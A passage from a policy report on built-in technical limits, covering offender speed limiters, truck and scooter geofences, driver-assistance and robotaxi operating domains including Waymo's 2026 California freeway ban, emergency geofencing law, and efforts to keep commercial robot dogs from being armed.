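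One driver has already got into trouble for tampering, according to Hurd. One case among 100 drivers in four months is a low rate, but it includes only tampering that was detected. Drivers have also complained that the device sometimes mistakes which road they are on. This error is more serious than it would be in an ordinary European car, because these drivers cannot turn the device off and the override adds only 5 mph.

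Even so, offenders who can choose between a limiter and a licence that only lets them commute tend to choose the limiter. Supporters add that many people drive on suspended licences, and that jail costs far more. Virginia's programme is too new to show whether its drivers crash or reoffend less. The best evidence so far comes from New York's fleet, but city employees, unlike private offenders, risk their jobs if they misuse a vehicle.

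New York State adopted its own version in the budget that also regulated 3D printers. The owner of a vehicle that collects 16 or more speed camera tickets in New York City within 12 months must fit a limiter (WABC, *'Super speeder' drivers in New York will have to install speed-limiting devices*, 2026). Owners who refuse face rising fines and then lose the vehicle's registration (New York State Senate, *Sen. Gounardes’ Stop Super Speeders Act Included in State Budget*). The limiter stays in for at least a year after a first offence and two years after a second within ten years (Global NCAP, *New York mandates ISA for “super-speeders”*).

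Unlike Virginia, which relies on courts to convict people, New York uses cameras to identify vehicles, so it can act without a police stop or a trial. However, the person who has to pay for the limiter may not be the one who was speeding.

Other states have chosen different thresholds. Illinois will require a device after two offences in a year, according to Miletich's *Pritzker signs plan requiring speed control devices for reckless drivers*. Washington State, New Mexico, Georgia and Maryland are also setting up programmes, and legislators in ten more states introduced bills in 2026. In America, programmes that fit limiters only to the worst offenders' cars have spread much faster than any proposal to fit them to everyone's.

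### Sweden's geofenced trucks

On 7 April 2017 a man hijacked a delivery truck in central Stockholm and drove it down Drottninggatan, a busy pedestrian street, killing five people. The Swedish government then asked its transport agency to test whether geofences could control heavy vehicles in cities. The truck makers Volvo and Scania joined the work, along with the cities of Stockholm and Gothenburg.

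Much of their testing had more to do with everyday traffic than with terrorism. In Gothenburg, Volvo buses slowed down automatically in chosen zones. In Stockholm, a Scania hybrid truck switched to its quiet electric motor in the city centre so it could deliver at night. Both companies went on to sell zone services to fleet operators, who choose whether to use them. Sweden did not make geofences compulsory for trucks.

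A working geofence could have made the Stockholm attack less deadly. Built-in limits work best against people like the attacker, a thief with only minutes to spare, and a truck held to walking pace would have given people more time to get away. But the system would have needed to apply the brakes, because a truck entering the street at speed would have kept rolling if only its engine power were cut. The city could not simply have banned trucks from the zone, because shops and restaurants in pedestrian streets need deliveries.

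Geofencing is more convincing as a way to slow ordinary drivers near schools than as a defence against deliberate attacks. An attacker who planned ahead could choose an older truck, a foreign one or a rented van without a geofence. Bollards stop all of these without relying on a map. Automatic emergency braking can also help, because it reacts to what is in front of the vehicle wherever it is. German media reported that such a system cut short the truck attack on a Berlin Christmas market in December 2016.

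### Rental scooters

Companies that rent out electric scooters can impose limits that would be very hard to impose on private owners. Each rental scooter reports its position to the company, which maps slow zones, no-ride zones and no-parking zones. The motor reduces power in a slow zone and cuts out in a no-ride zone. The company can redraw a zone overnight for every scooter it has in the city.

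The rider agrees to these terms for a trip of perhaps ten minutes and has little reason to tamper with a machine that someone else will use next. The company knows who is riding, can fine them or close their account, and regularly collects its scooters for repair. It also needs the city's permission to operate, so the city can demand zones without passing a law that binds every manufacturer. People who buy a scooter have it to themselves for years, and most private scooters have no zones.

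Positioning is the main technical weakness. Satellite receivers are usually accurate to a few metres under open sky but can be much further out between tall buildings, so they may not be able to distinguish a pavement from the cycle lane beside it. Delay adds to the error. A scooter travelling at 20 km/h that takes three seconds to respond will be about 17 metres inside a slow zone before it starts to brake. Cities can draw larger zones to compensate, but then scooters slow down on streets where riders are allowed to go faster. An unexpected loss of power in traffic can also be dangerous.

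A low speed limit may also lead scooter riders to move onto the pavement. IIHS researchers compared Washington, where rental scooters were limited to 10 mph, with Austin, where they could reach 20. Riders in Washington were slower but more likely to use the pavement, probably because they felt unsafe among cars at that speed. This displaces some of the risk from riders to pedestrians, which a count of speeding scooters would not show. Streets and habits also differ between the two cities, so the limit may not explain the whole difference.

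Evidence on injuries is harder to interpret. Hospitals in Helsinki treated fewer injured scooter riders after the city and the rental companies agreed on lower speeds in 2021. But the companies also stopped renting scooters late on weekend nights, when many riders are drunk, and that may have prevented more injuries than the lower speeds did. To separate the two effects, researchers would need to compare daytime injuries per trip inside and outside the slow zones.

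From late 2021, Paris had rental operators remotely limit their scooters to 10 km/h in about 700 zones. But in April 2023, voters in a low-turnout referendum backed a ban on rental scooters, and the rentals ended that September. Parisians could still ride their own scooters, which the city could not slow down remotely.

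## Driver-assistance systems and driverless cars confined to approved conditions

A system that steers a car may work well on a freeway but badly on a street with junctions and pedestrians. Carmakers therefore design each system for a limited set of conditions, called its operational design domain. A built-in limit can stop the system from running outside that domain. General Motors (GM) built such a limit into its Super Cruise system, while Tesla let drivers use its Autopilot system on roads it was not designed for.

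Drivers own those cars, but a driverless taxi, like a rental scooter, belongs to the company that runs it. The company can therefore change where all its cars may drive at once. Waymo, the driverless taxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, twice took its cars off freeways in 2026 because they kept driving into lanes that road crews had closed.

### Checking the road and checking the driver

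An operational design domain can be very narrow. When Mercedes-Benz won approval in 2023 to offer its Drive Pilot system in Nevada and California, the system worked only on certain freeways, in daylight and clear weather, and in heavy traffic moving at no more than 40 mph. It would not switch on unless those conditions were met, but while it was on, the driver could look away from the road.

The car has to check every condition to enforce a limit like this. It compares its position with a map of approved roads and uses its sensors to check conditions such as speed, lane markings and rain. Each extra condition makes a wrongful refusal more likely. If a car checks five conditions, and each check wrongly fails 1% of the time, independently of the others, the system will refuse to start about 5% of the time when conditions are fine (1 − 0.99⁵). The car must also recognise that the approved conditions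 are about to end, early enough for the driver to take over.

Most systems on sale are less capable than Drive Pilot. Autopilot and Super Cruise steer, accelerate and brake, but the driver has to keep watching the road and step in at once if the system makes a mistake. The car therefore checks that the driver is paying attention. A sensor can detect the small forces of hands on the steering wheel, or a camera can follow the driver's head and eyes. If the driver fails the check, the car gives increasingly urgent warnings and may slow to a stop.

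Monitoring the driver's attention doesn't replace checking that the road is approved. An attentive driver could in theory correct any mistake, but people are bad at watching a machine that hardly ever fails, and a system is likely to fail more often outside its design conditions. Monitoring is still needed on approved freeways, because a driver can fall asleep there.

### Autopilot and Super Cruise

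Tesla released Autopilot in October 2015. The company told owners to use the steering feature only on controlled-access highways, which have entry and exit ramps and no cross traffic. But drivers could switch it on almost anywhere the car could detect suitable lane markings.

In May 2016, a Tesla driver near Williston, Florida, was using Autopilot on a highway with side roads when a truck turned across his path. Neither he nor the car braked, and he died. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but cannot make rules, found that Autopilot had been active for 37 minutes of the trip and had detected his hands on the wheel for only 25 seconds of that time. It concluded in 2017 that Tesla's design had allowed him to disengage from driving for long periods and to use the system in ways the company warned against. It also considered steering force a poor measure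 of attention, because a driver can hold the wheel without looking at the road.

The NTSB asked Tesla and five other carmakers to limit driver-assistance systems to the conditions they were designed for, and to find better ways of sensing whether the driver was engaged. The other five replied, but Tesla had still not formally replied in October 2021, when the board's chair, Jennifer Homendy, wrote to Elon Musk about it.

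After a very similar fatal crash at Delray Beach, Florida, in 2019, Tesla told NTSB investigators that limits based on the operational design domain did not apply to a system that a driver supervises, because the driver decides where to use it. DJI later gave much the same reason for withdrawing its hard blocks on drones. The argument depends on the driver paying attention, and the drivers in both Florida crashes were not.

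GM launched Super Cruise in 2017. Drivers could take their hands off the wheel, but only on about 130,000 miles of divided highway in the United States and Canada that GM had mapped. A camera on the steering column checked that the driver was looking ahead. If the driver ignored warnings, the car would stop and contact an emergency operator.

This approach stops people from using the system on good roads that GM has not mapped, and somebody has to keep the map up to date. GM has reduced the first problem by enlarging the map. In 2024 it announced that the map would grow to about 750,000 miles, with additions that include some undivided highways. The company that draws a geofence decides how cautious to be, and it has a reason to allow more roads if its rivals do.

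Crash counts are a poor measure of how much safer GM's approach is, because far more Teslas were on the road with such a system and Tesla automatically receives crash data from its cars. The *Washington Post* provided more direct evidence in 2023, when it identified at least eight fatal or serious crashes on roads where drivers should not have been using Autopilot. A check of which road the car was on could have kept Autopilot off, although some of the drivers might have crashed anyway.

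### The recall of two million Teslas

NHTSA began investigating Autopilot in 2021 after Teslas hit parked emergency vehicles, and it eventually reviewed 956 crashes. In 59 of the 109 frontal crashes for which it had enough detail, an attentive driver could have seen the hazard at least five seconds before impact. The agency found at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse by the driver apparently played a part. It called Tesla an industry outlier for combining weak checks on the driver with few limits on how people could use the system.

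In December 2023 Tesla recalled about 2 million cars, nearly all it had sold in the United States. It did not agree with NHTSA's analysis but sent out a software update that made warnings more prominent, added checks when a driver used the steering feature away from controlled-access highways, and suspended the feature for drivers who repeatedly failed to pay attention. The update did not meet the NTSB's main recommendation, which was to confine Autopilot to the roads for which Tesla had designed it.

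NHTSA closed the investigation in April 2024 and immediately opened another into whether the recall had worked. Cars with the update had continued to crash, and the agency's early tests had raised concerns. Part of the remedy required the owner to opt in, and drivers could easily reverse it. The people who most need such a limit are the least likely to choose it, as with voluntary speed limiters on trucks.

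Tesla stopped offering Autopilot on new cars in the United States and Canada in January 2026, TechCrunch reported. New buyers get ordinary cruise control and must subscribe to Full Self-Driving (Supervised) if they want the car to steer. Tesla also avoided a suspension of its California licence by dropping marketing terms that the state considered misleading, according to Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue* (2026).

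The change does not settle the argument over Autopilot, because millions of older cars still have it and Tesla intends its replacement for city streets as well as freeways. Checking which road the car is on would rarely block such a system, so safety depends even more on the driver. NHTSA opened an investigation into the replacement in October 2025, after reports that cars using it had run red lights or driven into opposing lanes. Two months later, Musk said the latest version would let drivers text while using it, depending on the traffic, although most American states ban texting at the wheel. Tesla had tightened its attention checks with a software update and could loosen them the same way.

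### Does monitoring keep drivers attentive?

IIHS published its first ratings of these safeguards in March 2024. To earn the top rating, a system had to monitor the driver's eyes and hands and give more than one type of warning, escalating quickly. If the driver still did not respond, it had to slow the car, call for help and stay off for the rest of the trip. The driver also had to approve every lane change, and the system could not run if the driver had unfastened the seat belt or turned off automatic emergency braking.

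None of the 14 systems earned the top rating of "good". A Lexus system was "acceptable", Super Cruise and a Nissan system were "marginal", and the other 11 were "poor", including Autopilot and Ford's BlueCruise. Manufacturers have since changed their software, so these results are now mostly of historical interest. The criteria also did not require a system to stay on suitable roads. BlueCruise scored badly even though, like Super Cruise, it allowed hands-free driving only on mapped highways.

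Cameras detect inattention much sooner than steering sensors do. In 2022 the American Automobile Association had test drivers imitate distraction in four cars. The two that used cameras warned the driver about 50 seconds earlier on average than the two that used steering sensors. A car travelling at 65 mph covers nine-tenths of a mile in that time.

An early warning is useful only if it changes what the driver does. In another IIHS study, published in 2024, 14 people each drove a Tesla for a month. They covered more than 12,000 miles with Autopilot and received 3,858 attention warnings. In about half of these cases, the sensor failed to detect that the driver had at least one hand on the wheel, because the driver was not moving the wheel enough.

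The number of warnings that escalated past the first reminder fell by 64% between the first week and the last. Drivers had learned to respond sooner, but they may have learned only how to silence the warning, for example by nudging the wheel before going back to their phones. The study had few participants and no comparison group without warnings, so it is better evidence that monitoring changes behaviour than that it prevents crashes.

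A system with strong safeguards can also make people overconfident. IIHS reported in 2022 that 53% of Super Cruise users and 42% of Autopilot users were comfortable treating their cars as fully self-driving, compared with 12% of users of Nissan's simpler system. Of the three, only Super Cruise let drivers take their hands off the wheel for long periods, which may explain more of its users' confidence than its safeguards do.

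Even together, monitoring and a map cannot prevent every crash. In early 2024, two Fords using BlueCruise hit stationary cars on freeways at night, killing three people. The roads were of the approved kind, but the system had trouble detecting stationary vehicles at high speed. Some drivers also try to defeat the monitoring, and regulators have acted against companies that sold devices designed to fool it.

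### A boundary that passengers cannot move

Passengers in a driverless taxi have much less opportunity to misuse the system. They choose a destination in an app, and the company refuses the trip if it lies outside the service area. They have the car only briefly and can easily take an ordinary taxi instead. People outside the cars have sometimes immobilised them on purpose, but this does not send the cars anywhere forbidden. The limit therefore mainly has to control the company.

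California uses permits to confine driverless cars to approved conditions. The *Order to Adopt*, the rules that California's Department of Motor Vehicles adopted in April 2026, requires a company to name its cars' operational design domain, the conditions in which they are designed to drive themselves. The company must also certify that the cars are "designed to be incapable" of driving themselves outside it. To enlarge the domain of an ordinary passenger car, the company must test for at least 25,000 miles in the new conditions and update its safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the cars are safe. Driverless heavy trucks may use only specified routes and must mostly stay off local roads with speed limits of 25 mph or less.

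The regulator approves the outer boundary, and the company decides how much of the area inside it to serve. CBS News' *California DMV expands permitted areas for Waymo robotaxis* (2025) reports that until November 2025 Waymo's permit covered the San Francisco Peninsula, San Jose and an area mainly within the Los Angeles city limits. The DMV then expanded the permitted area, but Waymo still needed permission from the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) to carry passengers in San Diego. In August, a letter from CPUC (2026) addressed the updated passenger safety plan Waymo had submitted for the larger area.

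Owning the cars also makes it much easier to correct a fault. In spring 2026 Waymo recalled about 3,800 vehicles because the software might let them drive on to a flooded road, a fault described in NHTSA's *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026). As a temporary remedy, Waymo updated its maps and tightened the cars' weather limits. Fox Business reports that all of them had the change by 20 April, four days before the recall began. Waymo did not need to find owners or persuade them to accept the update, whereas Tesla's recall had depended partly on its customers.

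### Emergency geofencing in California

An emergency such as a building fire can make part of a driverless car's usual service area temporarily unsuitable. San Francisco's fire department complained repeatedly in 2023 that driverless cars had got in the way of its crews. California responded with a law that lets emergency officials close an area to these cars at short notice.

The law took effect on 1 July 2026. Its text, reproduced in Counsel Stack's *California § 38751* (2024), allows any "emergency response official" to send a manufacturer an emergency geofencing message. These officials include police officers, emergency dispatchers and other first responders. The message can identify the area by an address, a junction or coordinates, and must state how long the restriction will last. An official can extend the restriction if necessary.

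The manufacturer then has two minutes to direct its driverless cars to stay out of the area, or to leave if they are already inside, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). If cars break the restriction, the DMV can restrict or suspend the company's permit.

The two-minute deadline applies to the company's instruction, not to clearing the area. A car travelling at 25 mph covers more than 0.8 miles in that time, so it could reach a fire before it receives the instruction. Fire engines may also block a car already inside the area from leaving.

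For this reason the law gives officials at the scene other ways to control a car. Companies must answer a dedicated emergency telephone line within 30 seconds, and most driverless vehicles must have a two-way voice link. The person who answers must be able to immobilise the car or move it as the official directs. If a car has manual controls for someone on board, police and firefighters must have access to them. The public does not get this override, so it adds little opportunity for misuse by passengers.

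An agency that wants to send these messages has to notify the manufacturer, which then has up to 30 business days to explain how to send them, so an agency that waits until its first big fire may be too late. The statute also does not specify how a company should check that a message is genuine, even though a false one could clear a district of driverless taxis.

Companies worried that the DMV would go further than the legislature intended. The department's *Final Statement of Reasons* describes comments that the draft rules created duties beyond those in the statute. The department changed the definition of an "avoidance area" so that the duty lasts only for the period an official sets or extends. The statute defines an emergency as a sudden, unexpected event requiring immediate action to protect life, health, property or essential services. This definition should discourage officials from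 using the power just to keep cars with cameras away from a lawful protest. It also excludes most roadworks, the cause of Waymo's biggest problem of the year, because crews plan them in advance.

### Waymo and the closed freeway lanes

In April 2026, Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past signs closing freeway ramps and into construction zones six times. On 18 May, seven Waymo cars in the San Francisco Bay Area passed between cones and entered lanes where crews were working. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo filled in, this happened because the software sometimes failed to recognise the construction zone and sometimes gave too much weight to avoiding other hazards on the freeway.

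Waymo responded by shrinking the operational design domain, restricting freeway driving while it worked on a permanent fix, according to a recall letter from NHTSA (2026). On 16 June it began installing software that recognised construction zones better, gave them more weight and slowed the car when it might be in one. Waymo also improved how it identified planned closures and how its remote staff could help a car that had entered one. It began returning to freeways on 25 June, and all 3,871 affected cars had the update by 29 June. In late July, Holt (2026) reported the return in *Waymos Are Starting To Run On Freeways Again*.

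Despite the fix, eight more incidents involving closed lanes occurred between 1 October and 6 November, according to Rivers (2026) in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. On 5 November three Waymo cars entered an active closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. According to Potter in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, another tried the next day to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280. An officer had to swerve in front of it to slow it down. Three more closed-lane incidents followed on 9 November.

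California's DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November. It found that they posed "an imminent hazard to public safety" (ABC News, *Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series of troubling incidents*, 2026). By the time the order became public on 17 November, Waymo had also suspended freeway rides in other states. It had been offering them in the Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin (Aguilar Prieto, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*, 2026). Rides on other streets continued.

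A more up-to-date map would have helped with some of these failures. The closures in Phoenix were planned, so Waymo could have routed its cars around them if it had received the information in a usable form. This would depend on every highway agency and contractor reporting when each closure actually starts and ends, since crews can run late or move their cones during the night.

But a better map would not have prevented all of the cars' failures. A car that gives too little weight to a construction zone may enter it even if the map is perfect. No map could have shown the highway patrol's traffic break, because the police create one by driving slowly across the lanes. The car has to recognise such a boundary for itself. An emergency geofencing message would be a poor tool for this, because a company has two minutes to respond, and at 40 mph the patrol cars would travel 1.3 miles in that time.

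It is much easier to keep cars off freeways altogether, because freeway locations rarely change and a car can almost always tell from its map whether its route includes one. The DMV's order therefore replaced a precise rule that Waymo's cars could not follow reliably (stay out of closed lanes) with a crude one that they could. The crude rule blocks many harmless trips. It may also shift some risk to other streets, because cars that avoid freeways have to drive among junctions, cyclists and pedestrians, where crashes are generally more common per mile.

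Waymo points out that nobody was hurt and that no collisions occurred in the closed lanes, but 11 incidents are too few to show that the danger was small. If each had carried a one in ten chance of injuring someone, there would still have been a 31% chance of no injuries (0.9¹¹). Potter notes that the company also claims 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers over all its driverless miles. That average can be accurate even if one small group, such as people who repair freeways at night, faces unusual danger.

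The order shows how much power a permit gives a regulator. Nobody could require DJI to keep its geofence, and the NTSB could only write to Tesla. But the DMV removed a class of road from Waymo's permit six days after the Burlingame incident, and Waymo could apply the change to its entire fleet remotely. The April 2026 rules had confirmed that the department could limit where a company's cars drive, how fast, in what weather and how many it runs. The department can therefore respond to a specific fault without closing the whole service. It had closed one in 2023, when it suspended the driverless permits of Waymo's rival Cruise after a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian.

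Waymo chose to stop freeway rides in Arizona, Florida and Texas, where the California DMV has no authority. Accounts differ on whether the DMV's order covers testing as well as rides. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026) says that it does, while Potter reports that Waymo was still testing on freeways with trained specialists behind the wheel. Both could be right if the tests took place in other states or if the order applied only to cars without a driver.

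Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that Waymo filed two recalls with NHTSA on 19 November. One concerned how its cars respond to police directing traffic by hand, and Waymo had already installed the fix. The other concerned closed freeway lanes and covered 4,488 vehicles, apparently the whole fleet. It had no permanent remedy, and according to Rivers, keeping the cars off freeways was still the only solution at the end of November.

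Waymo has to show the DMV that its cars can safely detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards before they can return to California's freeways. The department has given no date. It has good reason to ask for more than another software update. The one in June failed, and NHTSA is examining whether an update from late 2025 stopped Waymo's cars from passing school buses with flashing red lights. Most of the violations NHTSA is looking at took place after the company said it had installed that update.

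## Efforts to keep commercial robots from being armed

California could take Waymo's driverless cars off freeways because one company owned and controlled them all, but most robot dogs belong to whoever buys them, and one popular model costs $1,600. In October 2022, six robotics companies pledged not to arm their robots or help anyone else do so, and to look for technical features that would reduce the risk. None of them appears to have announced a finished feature since, and Chinese state television has shown soldiers training with armed robots made by one of the six companies, Unitree.

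### The 2022 pledge

Boston Dynamics, the American company that makes the four-legged robot Spot, organised the pledge not to weaponise general-purpose robots. Unitree, Agility Robotics, ANYbotics, Clearpath Robotics and Open Robotics also signed it. The full letter, in Axios' *Boston Dynamics pledges not to weaponize its robots* (2022), covers robots that can reach places earlier machines could not. The companies said they were reacting to a few people who had publicised makeshift efforts to arm robots that anyone could buy. They feared that armed robots would hurt people and turn the public against the industry.

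The companies promised not to weaponise their robots or software or support others in doing so. Boston Dynamics still bans weapons in its December 2025 terms. Unitree's robots have reached armed forces that the company says it does not supply, so it is disputed whether Unitree has kept the promise.

They also promised to review customers' intended uses "when possible". Boston Dynamics says it discusses planned uses with prospective customers and keeps working with them after the sale. Before the pledge, it refused to supply a Spot for a haunted house, according to a 2020 Associated Press interview carried by NDTV. This review is practical for a robot that costs about $75,000 and sells mostly to organisations. It is much harder for Unitree, which sells consumer models on Amazon, according to ThreatBeat.

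The companies' promise about technology was their weakest, because they agreed only "to explore" features that could reduce the risk. Boston Dynamics' current terms do not describe any sensor or software that detects weapons. The Independent reported in October 2022 that Unitree did not appear to include any safeguards against weaponisation.

A feature that keeps a robot from being armed would be difficult to design. Customers buy robot dogs to carry equipment, and a weapon can weigh as much as a camera or a gas detector, so the robot could not reliably detect one by weight. Software that refuses dangerous instructions may never receive any, because the robot only has to carry the weapon. A robot could refuse to walk with any equipment its maker had not approved, but that would block the home-made instruments that university laboratories attach. It would also let the maker decide whose accessories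 customers could buy.

Printer makers adopted the banknote detector voluntarily, but central banks had developed it and supplied it for free. Robot makers would have to develop a weapon detector themselves, and would lose sales if it often blocked harmless equipment.

### What a maker can do after the sale

Without a built-in limit on weapons, makers depend on contracts and any control they keep over the robot. The December 2025 version of Boston Dynamics' *Spot Terms and Conditions of Sale* (2020) forbids using the robot as a weapon, to enable a weapon, or to harm or intimidate a person or animal. A customer who does so loses the warranty and the software licence, and the company may disable some or all of the robot's functions. The usual cap on damages also does not apply.

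Unitree's published terms are milder. In the manual for its Go2 robot dog, Unitree describes the product as a civilian robot and "kindly" asks users not to make dangerous modifications. A separate disclaimer has users promise to use the robot only for legitimate purposes. Under Unitree's *Terms & Policies*, unauthorised modification ends the warranty, but losing the warranty on a $1,600 robot would hardly deter someone planning a violent crime. A distributor's safety manual for the company's humanoid robots, Legit's *Varnostna Navodila Unitree Humanoids*, is more explicit and prohibits military applications and the use of weapons.

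Contracts are also much less effective once a robot has a new owner, who may never have agreed to them. Boston Dynamics does not let customers transfer Spot's software licence, so a second-hand buyer could own the robot without a clear right to run it. That gives the company grounds to refuse help, but it does not prevent the buyer from using the robot.

A lease gives the maker more control than a sale does. Under Boston Dynamics' *Spot Terms and Conditions of Lease* (2023), the company still owns the robot. Customers may not sublet it without written consent, and the company can inspect it after ten days' notice and repossess it if they break the lease. The company can also act before any harm occurs if it has credible information that a customer intends to break an important term. This makes it more like a scooter rental company, although the customer keeps the robot for much longer and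 could hide it.

Refusing repairs works slowly. A security company that armed its robots might eventually need spare parts, but someone planning a single attack needs the robot to work only once. The sanction is even weaker for cheap robots like the Go2, which costs about 1/47 as much as a Spot, because the owner can replace a broken one.

Remote disabling could be faster, but the maker first has to learn of the misuse. According to Boston Dynamics' *Spot Privacy Notice*, the robot sends performance data to the company only when connected to the internet, and owners can turn this off. A robot that stays offline also cannot receive an order to shut down.

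A licence that expires avoids part of this problem, because the robot stops working unless the maker renews the licence. In the 2020 interview, a Boston Dynamics vice president said the company could decline to renew a customer's licence, which would eventually deactivate the robot. If a licence lasted 30 days, an armed robot could work offline for up to 30 days after its last renewal. A shorter period would stop it sooner, but would also be more likely to shut down a harmless robot at a mine or disaster site with no connection.

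The power to disable robots remotely also creates risks. A maker could use it in a commercial dispute, or an intruder in the maker's systems could stop every robot at once. A fire brigade might accept those risks from a supplier it trusts, but a government would be less willing to accept them from a company in a rival country.

Makers can also restrict low-level controls. Boston Dynamics sells researchers a separate licence to program Spot's joints directly, and warns that the robot may then behave in unexpected ways. Withholding this access from ordinary customers can prevent accidents and some dangerous movements, but it does little to stop someone from arming the robot, since a robot can carry a weapon while walking normally.

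A buyer refused by one maker can also go to another. Unitree had more than 60% of the world market for four-legged robots by unit sales in 2023, according to ThreatBeat, so a limit built into its robots would affect more users than one built into Spot. Ghost Robotics, an American maker that did not sign the pledge, sells to the United States and allied governments. Its chief executive said before the pledge that the company would not dictate how those governments used its robots, and arms manufacturers have fitted guns to some of the robots.

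### Armed robots and what their makers said

Two months before the pledge, a robot dog closely resembling Unitree's Go1 appeared at a Moscow arms fair carrying a rocket launcher. Unitree's co-founder Chen Li told the South China Morning Post that all the company's products were for civilians and that it did not support military applications. The company could not trace the robot and blamed resellers. That is plausible for a cheap product, but it also showed that Unitree's control over its robots ended soon after the sale.

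China's army has since shown armed robot dogs several times. CNN (2024) reported that in a May 2024 exercise with Cambodia, a remotely controlled robot dog carrying a rifle led soldiers into a simulated building. The Wire China identified the robot as Unitree's. Chinese state television had also shown rifle-carrying robot dogs in a November 2023 exercise with five South-East Asian countries.

Unitree denied supplying the army, according to a Financial Times report cited by ThePrint. It later told The Wire China that it did no business with military-affiliated parties. ThreatBeat describes another exercise, held at a vocational college in Chongqing in July 2025, in which Unitree robots carried rifles and rocket launchers. The next month Unitree said it had "always been a civilian robotics company" and that third parties had made all the military modifications.

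Even if that is true, Unitree may have made the modifications easier. Kharon, a company that sells data on sanctions and trade risks, found Chinese procurement records of Unitree sales to universities that had supplied equipment to army units. The records do not prove that Unitree knew where any particular robot would go. But a public university is easier to check than an anonymous buyer, and the pledge included reviewing customers when possible.

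Younten (2026), in *Quadrupedal Robots on the Roof of the World*, goes further and writes that Unitree has confirmed supplying army formations through such universities, which conflicts with the company's public denials. Younten also describes modified Go2s in Chinese army exercises near the Indian border from 2024. In a March 2025 drill, however, the Unitree robot was used for supplies and reconnaissance, while a different model, the Robot Wolf, carried the weapons.

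An army that can order a purpose-built armed robot does not need to adapt a civilian one, so a built-in block in the Go2 would at most have delayed it. Younten relied largely on Chinese state media and official military accounts, which have an interest in making the robots look effective. Younten also notes that the robots' batteries reportedly last less than five hours and that many military units lack the skills to use such systems.

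Newer Unitree models have raised the same suspicions. *China's newest robotic wolf climbs rocks, and carries heavy loads* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that an armed version of the company's wheeled AS2-W appeared in military drills weeks before the robot was unveiled. If the robot was not yet on sale then, an ordinary reseller could not have supplied it.

Private owners have armed robots too. Kelly Peterson, a lawyer for Boston Dynamics, told Massachusetts legislators in July 2025 that people on YouTube were "mounting machine guns to robot dogs and selling flamethrower-equipped robots" (Wessling 2025, *Experts support Massachusetts bill to ban weaponized robots*). She did not say how many such robots there were. No one appears to publish a count of armed commercial robots or of injuries they have caused. Most documented cases are demonstrations, so they are better evidence that people can arm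 these robots than of how often anyone would use one in a crime.

### Laws against arming robots

Boston Dynamics wanted a law because its own terms could not bind other companies' customers. It helped to develop a Massachusetts bill, first filed in 2023, that would ban making, selling or operating a robot or drone with a mounted weapon. The bill would also ban using a robot to threaten, harass or physically restrain someone. The first version set fines of $5,000 to $25,000, according to the ACLU of Massachusetts, a civil liberties group that supported it. Brendan Schulman, one of the bill's advocates, had moved from DJI to Boston Dynamics and would later criticise DJI for dropping its geofence.

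Legislators held a hearing on a new version of the bill, S.1208, in July 2025. Wessling reports that it exempted the US military, its contractors and the state's National Guard. Police could use armed robots to dispose of explosives or to destroy property when someone was in imminent danger of death. They would need a warrant to send a robot into a building if an officer would need a warrant to enter.

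The bill does not appear to have become law by December 2026. On 30 November, Guariglia (2026) wrote in the Electronic Frontier Foundation article *Four Things a Bill Prohibiting Weaponized Police Drones and Robots Must Do* that Americans had no laws protecting them from police use of armed drones and robots.

If passed, the Massachusetts bill would punish people who arm robots, but it would not require makers to build in limits that make robots harder to arm. The fines might stop a company from openly selling flamethrower robots, but they are unlikely to deter someone prepared to commit murder, who already faces a far heavier penalty. The 2023 version did allow for work on built-in limits, because the state's attorney general could let companies arm robots to test anti-weaponisation technology.

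The EU's Machinery Regulation, which applies from January 2027, sets safety requirements that robots must meet before they go on sale. *Embodied AI* (Perlo, Robey and colleagues, 2025) notes that the regulation covers machines that change their own behaviour and operate with varying autonomy. Such a machine must not "perform actions beyond its defined task and movement space". This rule resembles the operational design domain of a driverless car, and could require a built-in limit on where a robot goes.

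However, the rule is meant to keep the machine from straying into danger, and an owner could arm a robot that never leaves its permitted area. The regulation requires manufacturers to consider foreseeable misuse, but this means predictable human behaviour such as taking a shortcut. It also requires control systems to withstand foreseeable malicious interference by third parties, which covers a hacker who takes over someone else's robot. It does not require a robot to resist an owner who deliberately turns it into a weapon.

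American regulators have acted against the makers instead. In May 2025 the House Select Committee on China, in its *Letter to Secretary Hegseth, Secretary Lutnick, and Chairman Carr* (2025), asked the government to examine Chinese robot companies' support for China's army. On 28 July 2026 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which must authorise most devices that use radio, added foreign-made advanced robots to its list of security risks. Scripps News' *US bans foreign-made humanoid robots, targeting China over national security* (2026) reports that Beijing accused the United States of protectionism.

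*China's Unitree Robotics flags risks to future US sales under FCC restrictions* (Ma, 2026) explains that new foreign-made models will in principle be unable to get FCC authorisation, but Unitree's existing main products can stay on sale. Americans can therefore still buy the cheap robots already on the market, and the rule does not require American-made robots to resist arming. Over time, it could reduce the supply of cheap robots, but this would affect harmless users as well.

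Perlo and colleagues reviewed American, British and EU policy before these measures and found that most kinds of robot lacked a robust certification process, that there were few reliable tests of how safely AI-controlled robots behave, and that the rules for monitoring them after sale were vague. For example, one EU rule requires records of safety decisions to be kept for a year, while another requires at least six months.

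Their analysis has proved more accurate for walking robots than for vehicles. They thought driverless cars were easier to regulate because cars operate in a defined place, and California's 2026 rules now require companies to certify that their cars cannot drive themselves outside it. The United States has no comparable rule for robot dogs. The FCC's rule depends on where a company builds a robot, not on what the robot can do.

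Filling those gaps would still not be enough to keep people from arming robots. Perlo and colleagues want governments to make robots pass safety tests before the public can use them, and suggest testing whether robots stay within their intended conditions and resist hacking. A buyer could still arm a robot that had passed all of these tests. To address this, a certification scheme would also have to test how the robot responds when its owner attaches something dangerous, and someone would first have to build a safeguard that responds to such attachments.

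### Police, soldiers and researchers

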